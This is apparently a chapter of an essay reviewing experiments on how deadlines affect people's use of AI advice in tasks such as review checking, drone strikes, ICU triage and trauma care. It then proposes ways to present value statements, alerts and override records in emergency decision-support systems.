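Shorter deadlines don't always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered a question, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Cutting the time for that last step usually made them rely on the AI less.

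Hurried people may stick with whatever answer they already have, which is the AI's if they saw its advice first and their own if they had already answered. This would reconcile most of these findings. It would also fit the suspicion that hurried people say "no" to a trolley dilemma because that leaves things as they are.

But an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews fits this explanation poorly. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 online workers judge 24 reviews each, first on their own and then again after seeing the AI's verdict. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right half the time. Some workers saw only the AI's verdict, some also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and some read a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

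Every worker judged some of the reviews under each of three payment schemes:

- a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer
- the same bonus, with a loss of $0.80 for each wrong answer
- the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds

The time limit harmed workers who read the written explanations most. They corrected fewer of their own mistakes with the AI's help and gave up more of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The deadline therefore made them worse at telling good advice from bad, which is different from trusting the AI more or less. One worker said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

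The written explanations helped people use the advice well when there was no deadline, but time pressure removed that benefit. A value statement written as a sentence on the screen might fail in the same way. However, these explanations were poor reasons, because ChatGPT wrote them to justify a verdict it had been given and could have justified the opposite verdict just as fluently.

Unlike the deadline, the threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement, but it hardly changed their accuracy. The experiment tested these pressures separately, so it can't show whether a triage doctor, who faces high stakes and a deadline at once, would slow down because of the stakes or speed up because of the deadline.

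People in several of these experiments also finished well before they had to. Haduong and Smith's workers took about 20 seconds when they had 30, but about 30 when untimed. Swaroop and colleagues' participants spent about 41 seconds on an alien when the advice came first, although the recommended time was 60. Suter and Hertwig's students had eight seconds to judge a dilemma and used less than three. The participants treating aliens had some reason to hurry, since they were supposed to treat as many patients as possible, but the hotel reviewers gained nothing by finishing early. A visible countdown may therefore reduce thinking time more than the emergency itself does.

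### Drone operators with four seconds to decide

Salatino and colleagues' experiment is one of the few to combine a moral decision, an AI adviser and a deadline measured in seconds. They recruited 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. In each trial, participants saw a scenario with possible enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure, and decided whether to attack.

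In some scenarios, attacking was clearly right because only enemies were at risk, or clearly wrong because there were no enemies or far too much danger to civilians. In the moral scenarios, attacking would kill enemies but could well harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half. They made some decisions alone and some with an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. If they ran out of time, the next trial began.

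After each decision, participants saw an image of a good or bad outcome, then rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

| Comparison | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |
| Moral scenarios, 15 seconds | 73.8 |
| Moral scenarios, 4 seconds | 70.3 |

People felt less responsible when an AI advised them and when they had less time. Both differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible in every condition. The paper doesn't report that the AI made people feel even less responsible when the deadline was shorter.

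Salatino and colleagues predicted that time pressure would make participants rely more on the AI and that this would influence their decisions. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 1.8% of those that clearly didn't, and 60.3% of the moral ones. They reported no effect of either the AI or the deadline on these percentages.

This doesn't show that participants ignored the AI, because the share of attacks is a poor measure of reliance. Suppose a participant working alone attacks in 60 of 100 moral scenarios, and an AI then recommends attacking in a different set of 60. If she follows it every time, she still attacks in 60, even though she relies on it completely. To detect over-reliance, researchers need to know how often people agreed with the AI and how often it was wrong, and the paper gives neither figure.

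The lower responsibility ratings are weak evidence that time pressure can lead to over-reliance on AI, though Salatino and colleagues treat them as support for that idea in their discussion. Someone who had four seconds to decide whether to fire may reasonably feel less responsible because she had less chance to think. She could also check the AI's advice carefully and still feel that she shared the decision with it. Participants also saw images of the outcome before they rated their responsibility, which may have influenced the ratings.

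The experiment suggests that a deadline and an AI adviser each slightly weaken people's sense of responsibility, including in the moral cases where supporters of value statements most want people to feel it. The paper doesn't describe the AI as giving a reason for its advice, so it is unknown whether a value statement would restore any of that sense of responsibility.

### Explained and unexplained forecasts in triage

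In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to review the records of 59 critically ill patients within four hours. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI system's estimate, gave a second estimate, and then chose intensive or palliative care. They spent about three minutes on each patient.

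The physicians believed that two different AI systems were helping them. In fact both gave the same survival estimate for a given patient, and one added a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most. Laxar and colleagues measured the effect of the advice like this:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{second estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{advice}}$$

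If a physician first estimates 60%, the system estimates 30%, and she then revises her estimate to 50%, the weight she gave the advice is 10/30, or about 0.33. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

Physicians gave the system's figure a median weight of 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it, a difference that chance could explain. In 30% of cases, they didn't change their own figure at all. In the rest, they typically moved it about halfway towards the system's.

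The chart may have changed how participants felt about the system, although it didn't change how they used it. When Laxar and colleagues asked months later, those who still remembered rated their trust in the system with the chart at 7 out of 10, and in the other at 4. This is another reason not to judge an explanation by whether people say they trust it.

The advice moved the typical estimate by only four percentage points, but that could be enough to decide who gets a bed. In the statistical model, a patient whom a physician rated at about 51% had a 50% chance of intensive care, and one rated at 71% had a 95% chance. By the same model, raising a rating from 51% to 55% would increase the chance to about 64%.

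The chart mixed real factors with fictional ones and gave them random values, and some physicians noticed that parts of it looked doubtful. Good doctors should give no extra weight to a bad explanation, so this result doesn't show that explanations are useless in triage. Laxar and colleagues suggest that physicians also had too little time to question the advice, but the experiment can't test that because every physician worked under the same time limit.

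The chart also explained only a forecast, and each physician had to decide what it meant for the patient. Some physicians said the purpose of triage was to get the most benefit from scarce resources, and others added that it should put the most urgent patients first. Two physicians could therefore have accepted the same forecast and sent the patient to different places. Laxar and colleagues didn't test whether stating a common aim would have made the physicians' decisions more alike.

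### The steps a deadline removes first

To judge a recommendation ethically, a person has to read it, check that it fits the facts, find out which value it serves, and decide whether that value justifies what must be given up in this case. The experiments suggest that haste harms the final judgement less than the steps before it. People in a hurry answered the sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did, but those dilemmas stated the moral question explicitly, whereas a doctor looking at a ranked list has to notice that there is one.

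When people are hurried, their checking of the advice seems to suffer first. They copied more bad answers about the aliens and caught fewer errors about the unmanned vehicles. Their reading of the reasons suffers too. The health professionals in the Dutch pandemic exercise skipped the explanations because patients were waiting. No experiment has timed each step separately, so the order is an inference.

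Under a short deadline, reading a value statement leaves less time to check the facts. If the earthquake coordinator spends five seconds reading that the system aims to save the most lives, she has five fewer seconds to notice that the headcount at site A is out of date. But checking the facts can't show her that the recommendation is guided by a value she would reject, so if she has time only for the facts, she won't examine the value.

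The experiments on reliance have mostly measured whether people catch factual errors, such as a wrong medicine or a misjudged review. They don't show how often hurried people catch a recommendation that is right about the facts but serves a value they reject. Researchers could help answer this with a drone task like Salatino and colleagues' by recording what each participant would have done alone, what the AI recommended and why, and what the participant finally did.

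Researchers would also have to vary the deadline and the value statement together, which takes more people than testing either alone. Suppose a value statement raises overrides of flawed recommendations from 20% to 40% when people have time, but has no effect when they are hurried. With one decision per person, researchers would need about 140 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the statement's effect depends on the deadline, at the usual 5% significance level. If the deadline only halved the effect, they would need about 600 in each group.

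## Fitting the value statement to the time available

People in a hurry check and read less, so a value statement has to be worth the seconds it takes to read. How long it can take depends on how fast the situation is getting worse and how likely the statement is to improve the decision. For the earthquake coordinator, who has one rescue team and three sites, both can be roughly estimated.

### What a minute of thought costs

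Suppose each person's chance of survival at site A falls by one percentage point for every minute the coordinator waits. Ten people are there, so a minute's delay costs 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 expected lives. Further thought pays only if

$$p\,g > c\,t$$

where *p* is the chance that it improves her choice, *g* is the gain if it does, *c* is the loss per minute and *t* is the number of minutes she spends.

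Suppose an aftershock has hit site A, and there is a 10% chance that only six of the ten people there are still alive. In that case, sending the team to A would save 1.8 lives and sending it to B would save 2.4, so a check that sent the team to B would save 0.6 more. On average, the check would save 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 lives, but a 36-second delay would lose as many. (This slightly overstates the loss, because it applies A's rate even when the team ends up at B.) The figures are only an illustration, and nobody could work them out during a rescue, but a planner could do it beforehand. The planner would find that the time worth spending on a check varies a lot. If survival chances fell a tenth as fast, the same check would be worth doing if it took less than six minutes.

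Delay can also change which site is best. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. If survival chances fall by one percentage point a minute at all three sites, the number of lives saved falls by 0.1 a minute at A and 0.04 at B. After ten minutes, choosing either would save 2.0 lives, and after that B is better. Waiting the first ten minutes therefore loses 1.0 lives, and waiting the next ten loses 0.4.

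Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, apply similar reasoning to what a screen should show. They worked on Vista, software that NASA engineers began using in 1993 to monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. An engineer who noticed a fault during a burn had to act quickly. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry would show an extra item of information *e* only if its net value is positive:

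$$\text{net value}(e) = U\left[\text{best action with } e,\ t(E+e)\right] - U\left[\text{best action without } e,\ t(E)\right]$$

Here *E* is the information already on the screen, *t* is the time an engineer needs to review it, and *U* is how good the action is, judged on all the data the computer has. An item that wouldn't change the action adds no value, so the time spent reading it makes its net value negative.

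By this rule, a coordinator who would send the team to A no matter what she read shouldn't have to read a value statement. The rule gives no weight to whether she can answer for the choice afterwards.

Each of these calculations already assumes a value, because somebody has to decide what counts as a gain. The 36 seconds come from counting lives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, if the coordinator reconsiders the aim itself, she will decide that B's 108 extra life-years matter more than A's 0.6 extra lives. Counted in life-years, reconsidering has an expected gain of 10.8 life-years and each minute of delay at A loses 1.2, so she could spend nine minutes on it. Counted in lives, reconsidering has an expected loss, because the only change it could lead to would save fewer people.

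A system that uses its own guiding value to calculate what is worth the decider's time will therefore never rate questioning that value as worthwhile. Horvitz and Barry's rule has the same limitation, since it evaluates every action by one expert model. This hardly matters when everyone wants the Shuttle to survive. But in triage people disagree about the aim, so those who adopt a policy need to set aside time themselves to debate that aim, well before the emergency.

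### Reading time

The statement "This ranking aims to save the most lives, not the most life-years" has twelve words. A coordinator reading four words a second, an ordinary pace for an adult reading plain English silently, would finish it in three seconds. Salatino and colleagues gave their drone operators 15 seconds in the slower blocks and 4 seconds in the faster ones, so reading the statement would take a fifth of the time in the slower blocks and three-quarters of it in the faster ones. Someone who is tired or reading in a second language might need six seconds and wouldn't finish in the faster blocks.

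At site A's rate of loss, 0.005 lives are lost in the three seconds it takes to read the statement. Reading it is worthwhile if it leads to a choice that saves 0.6 more lives at least once in 120 cases. The full seventy-word statement for the earthquake takes about 17 seconds to read, so it would have to lead to such a choice about once in 20 cases. A two-word cue such as "Most lives" takes half a second, but it only helps someone who already knows what it leaves out.

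When the coordinator reads the value statement matters as much as how long it is. If the guiding value is the same in every case, she can read it at the start of her shift, when nobody is waiting. Only the details that depend on the case, such as the rival option, have to appear with the recommendation.

### Recommendations in trauma care

Timing also mattered in an experiment with emergency staff. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested decision support for trauma resuscitation, in which a hospital team stabilises a badly injured patient. The 35 medical providers who took part, nearly all doctors, came from six American health systems. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care.

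Each participant worked through 12 online cases. The researchers had adapted these from the records of a children's hospital, choosing mostly borderline ones. In each case, a voice reported the patient's condition for about 90 seconds. Participants had to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether the patient needed a neurosurgical procedure. They could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the voice stopped.

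In three cases participants had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added risk levels and recommendations once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They excluded one participant's decisions because of technical problems, leaving 816 decisions.

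| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Participants were right about 56% of the time without AI and about two-thirds of the time with both information and recommendations. That difference is statistically significant, but the other two comparisons are not, so the experiment doesn't establish that recommendations add anything to a good display of the facts. The type of support had no detectable effect on how long people took.

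It isn't clear how much of the improvement the recommendations caused. In about a third of decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. The answers they settled on before that point were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the information display alone, although the two displays were identical until then. Some of this gap may be chance, and some may arise because the early group excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer. When a correct recommendation appeared, participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 203 decisions. Accuracy also didn't differ detectably between correct and incorrect recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation often prompted participants to think again, which would fit these results better than participants simply following it.

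Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and twelve said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found it useful to have to stop and think even when the AI was wrong, while a surgeon found disagreement with the AI "discomfiting". Several participants worried about over-reliance. Far fewer worried about the information display, which one resident called "pretty objective", although a display can also mislead by highlighting the wrong finding.

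The same surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". The transfusion decision illustrates how this could be true. Suppose withholding blood from someone who needs it is nine times as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't. The system should then recommend blood whenever the chance that the patient needs it exceeds 10%, because at 10% the expected harms are equal (9 × 0.10 = 1 × 0.90). If withholding it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

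One physician complained to the researchers that "medium risk" wouldn't tell him whether the system recommended treatment. A value statement could tell him that, and why, in twelve words: "Recommends blood above 10% risk, because a missed bleed is far worse." Mastrianni and colleagues didn't test anything like this. Before designing the displays, they asked 19 physicians which of six types of information they would consider, but the system's aim was not one of the six.

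The most useful finding for value statements is that people decide early. In about half of all decisions, participants gave a first answer before they heard the physical examination findings, and they changed their answers in only 11% of decisions. A value statement given with the final recommendation would often come after people have decided, so they should see it before the patient arrives.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

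Some designers would rather give no recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always names the best option and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision support resembles Bluster, and that people either ignore such advice or fixate on it. He calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. In his example, software for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three. The doctor picks one to explore and sees which features of the lesion count for and against it.

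Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people decide better when they see evidence without a recommendation. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw evidence for all three answers, without a recommendation, decided more accurately than those who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. They also relied less on wrong advice, though they made slightly less use of good advice.

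*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that someone earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal details. One group could click two buttons to open evidence for and against. On average, this group's estimates were the least accurate of the five, although the differences could be due to chance. Only 63% of the group opened both sets of evidence every time.

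| Help from the AI | Average seconds per decision |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 41 |
| Evidence that people could open | 52 |
| Evidence on the screen | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 57 |

Le and colleagues put their evidence on the screen from the start, which may partly explain the different results. The tasks also differed, and the AI in Kornowicz's experiment was not much better than the participants. Neither experiment involved an emergency. But the extra 10 to 16 seconds that evidence took in Kornowicz's experiment would mean losing about 0.02 lives at site A, and would use up most or all of a 15-second window.

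Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore, and says that Bluster can be useful if time is short. He also thinks software could save time in urgent settings by removing unlikely options. That seems reasonable for a diagnosis, but in a rescue, removing an option can hide a value. A system that dropped site C because it would save the fewest lives would also remove the option most likely to save at least one person.

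Evidence "for" and "against" also works differently when the question is whom to help. A lesion's colour counts for or against a diagnosis because of facts about skin cancer, but the ten people at site A count in its favour only if the aim is to save as many people as possible. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help to determine what the people affected value. A designer could name the value beside each point, such as "For A: most lives. Against A: fewest life-years", but the coordinator would then see several possible aims and no recommendation.

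That is a good way to debate a policy or handle a case the policy doesn't cover, but a poor way to apply a policy the rescue service has already adopted, because each coordinator would choose her own aim.

Miller cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every possibility open did little better. The best ones jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests a compromise for short deadlines, in which the AI gives a recommendation followed by the strongest point against it. In the earthquake case, that point is the 108 life-years at site B.

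### Seconds, minutes and hours

*Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that few examined urgency in any depth. The review suggests that urgency might justify more flexible standards in some emergencies, while high stakes might call for stricter ones. Triage is both urgent and high-stakes, so the best response is probably to shorten what the person deciding has to read without relaxing what the hospital must settle and test in advance.

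| Time to decide | What the system shows | What the decider can still judge | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A rehearsed cue, and an alert only when a rival value would change the choice | Whether this is an exception she has practised | She stops noticing alerts, or takes silence for agreement |
| Minutes | A label, the rival option and one switching point | Whether the aim is worth its cost today, and whether the key fact still holds | She considers only the rival on the screen, or uses an outdated switching point |
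| Hours | Every option scored under every value, with time for discussion | Whether the policy suits this case at all | Too much information, or a group that agrees too early |

When people have only seconds to decide, nearly all the ethical work has to be done beforehand. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) offer six guidelines for teams of people and AI agents. Such teams should anticipate what is coming, reallocate tasks as workloads change, prepare routines, adapt how much information people receive, keep trust at the right level, and monitor themselves continuously. The guidelines come from existing research and two expert workshops, and the paper reports no trial of them.

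The advice on prepared routines fits the shortest deadlines best. It includes "plays", an idea borrowed from sports playbooks for patterns of coordinated action that a team agrees on beforehand. A rescue service could rehearse one play for saving the most lives and another for reaching the worst injured first. "Most lives" on the screen would then refer to a play the coordinator has practised, including its exceptions.

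An alert could mark cases in which another value would favour a different choice. This adapts Horvitz and Barry's rule to check whether the choice would change under a different aim, as well as under different information. But the alert may go off too often. Suppose that a rival value disagrees with 300 of 1,000 recommendations, but the decider would change her mind in only 15 of those cases if she had time to reflect. Then 95% of the alerts are false alarms, and she will soon learn to ignore them. If the system alerts her only when the rival offers a large gain for a small loss, it might raise 40 alerts and catch 12 of the 15 cases. Seventy per cent of the alerts would still be false alarms, and she would miss three cases. Setting that limit is another value judgement, so whoever adopts the policy should make it.

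People also need to rehearse how they will respond to an alert, since nobody can weigh lives against life-years in four seconds. The rule might be to follow the adopted aim unless the case is on a short list of exceptions. A missing alert could mean either that the values agree or that the alert is broken, so the screen should show a small, steady mark when the comparison has run and found no conflict.

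When the coordinator has only minutes to decide, the screen could read: "Site A: most lives. Site B: 0.6 fewer lives, 108 more life-years. Go to B if fewer than eight are alive at A." Reading this takes about six seconds, and the delay reduces the expected number of lives saved by 0.01.

The switching point has to be updated as time passes. If chances fall by a percentage point a minute at every site, then after five minutes each person at A has a 25% chance and going to B would save 2.2 lives. Going to A would save only 2.0 if eight people were alive there, so the team should go to B if fewer than nine are alive at A. A coordinator who remembers "eight" from her first glance could send the team to the wrong place. But a screen is hard to read in a hurry if its layout keeps changing. Vista's designers enlarged the panel for a troubled engine but kept every panel in the same relative position,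 so engineers knew where to look. The same approach would work here, with only the number changing.

*Time-Critical Reasoning* reports that Vista's developers also experimented with showing how quickly the best action was losing value. A message such as "Each minute of delay loses 0.1 lives" would help the coordinator decide whether to wait for a headcount. It might also rush her, as visible countdowns may, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

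Neerincx and colleagues recommend giving people information in doses and agreeing beforehand how much an agent should report and when. They also propose reflective dialogues, in which an agent prompts people to question its output and consider trade-offs between values, and they think these could be particularly valuable under time pressure. The calculation of lives lost to delay gives a reason to doubt this. A 30-second dialogue would lose no lives in a training exercise, but at site A it would lose 0.05, so it would need at least a one-in-twelve chance of leading people to a choice that saves 0.6 more lives.

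**When staff have hours to decide**, as on a pandemic ward that must allocate a bed by this evening, they can use the full table. Evaluative AI seems best suited to this situation. Staff can ask what counts against the leading option and whether the policy's authors foresaw such a case.

A group with a few hours to decide faces different problems. It can still feel pressed for time, and Neerincx and colleagues note that groups under time pressure tend to hurry towards consensus and stop comparing alternatives. One remedy is for each person to write down a choice and a reason before anyone speaks. The group should also set a time at which the adopted policy applies if they haven't agreed, because the patients may be getting worse while they talk.

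### Overriding and recording the reason

Rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If the coordinator can accept with one tap but must type an explanation to refuse, she has a reason to accept that is unrelated to the people at the three sites. Ten seconds of typing would also mean about 0.017 more lives lost at site A, so the team should leave first and she can explain afterward.

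When the decision-maker has only seconds, the system can save the recommendation, the forecasts, the guiding value and whether an alert appeared. She explains her decision in the debriefing, preferably before she learns how the rescue turned out, since a bad outcome can change how she remembers her thinking. When she has minutes, she can tap one of four reasons: the facts have changed, the policy doesn't cover this case, the order is unlawful or unsafe, or she disagrees with the aim.

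For decisions that take hours, Miller describes a fuller record that includes the choice, the evidence for and against it, and the alternatives with the reasons for rejecting them. It should also cover evidence that the person had and the software didn't. For example, an override that looks arbitrary in the log would make sense if the nurse knew that the patient had refused ventilation but nobody had entered the refusal in the file.

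Recording a recommendation can discourage doctors from overriding it. Some doctors studied by Mastrianni and colleagues feared legal trouble if they went against a recommendation, particularly one that stayed in the patient's record. A surgical resident said junior doctors might be more afraid to disagree because they would assume the AI had learned from the best standard. Others thought ignoring the AI could cause distrust within the team. Mastrianni and colleagues therefore call for clear policies on users' responsibility and legal protection, with separate provisions for different team roles where necessary.

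A hospital could reduce the fear further by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. Otherwise only people who disagree have to explain themselves, and following the system becomes safer for their careers. The sample would also show whether people who accept a recommendation know what it is meant to achieve, which a count of overrides can't show.

Reviewers should then sort the overrides by reason before they draw conclusions from the total. If people made forty overrides because headcounts were out of date, the sites need to improve their reporting, but if they made all forty knowing the facts and rejecting the aim, the rescue service has a reason to reopen its policy.
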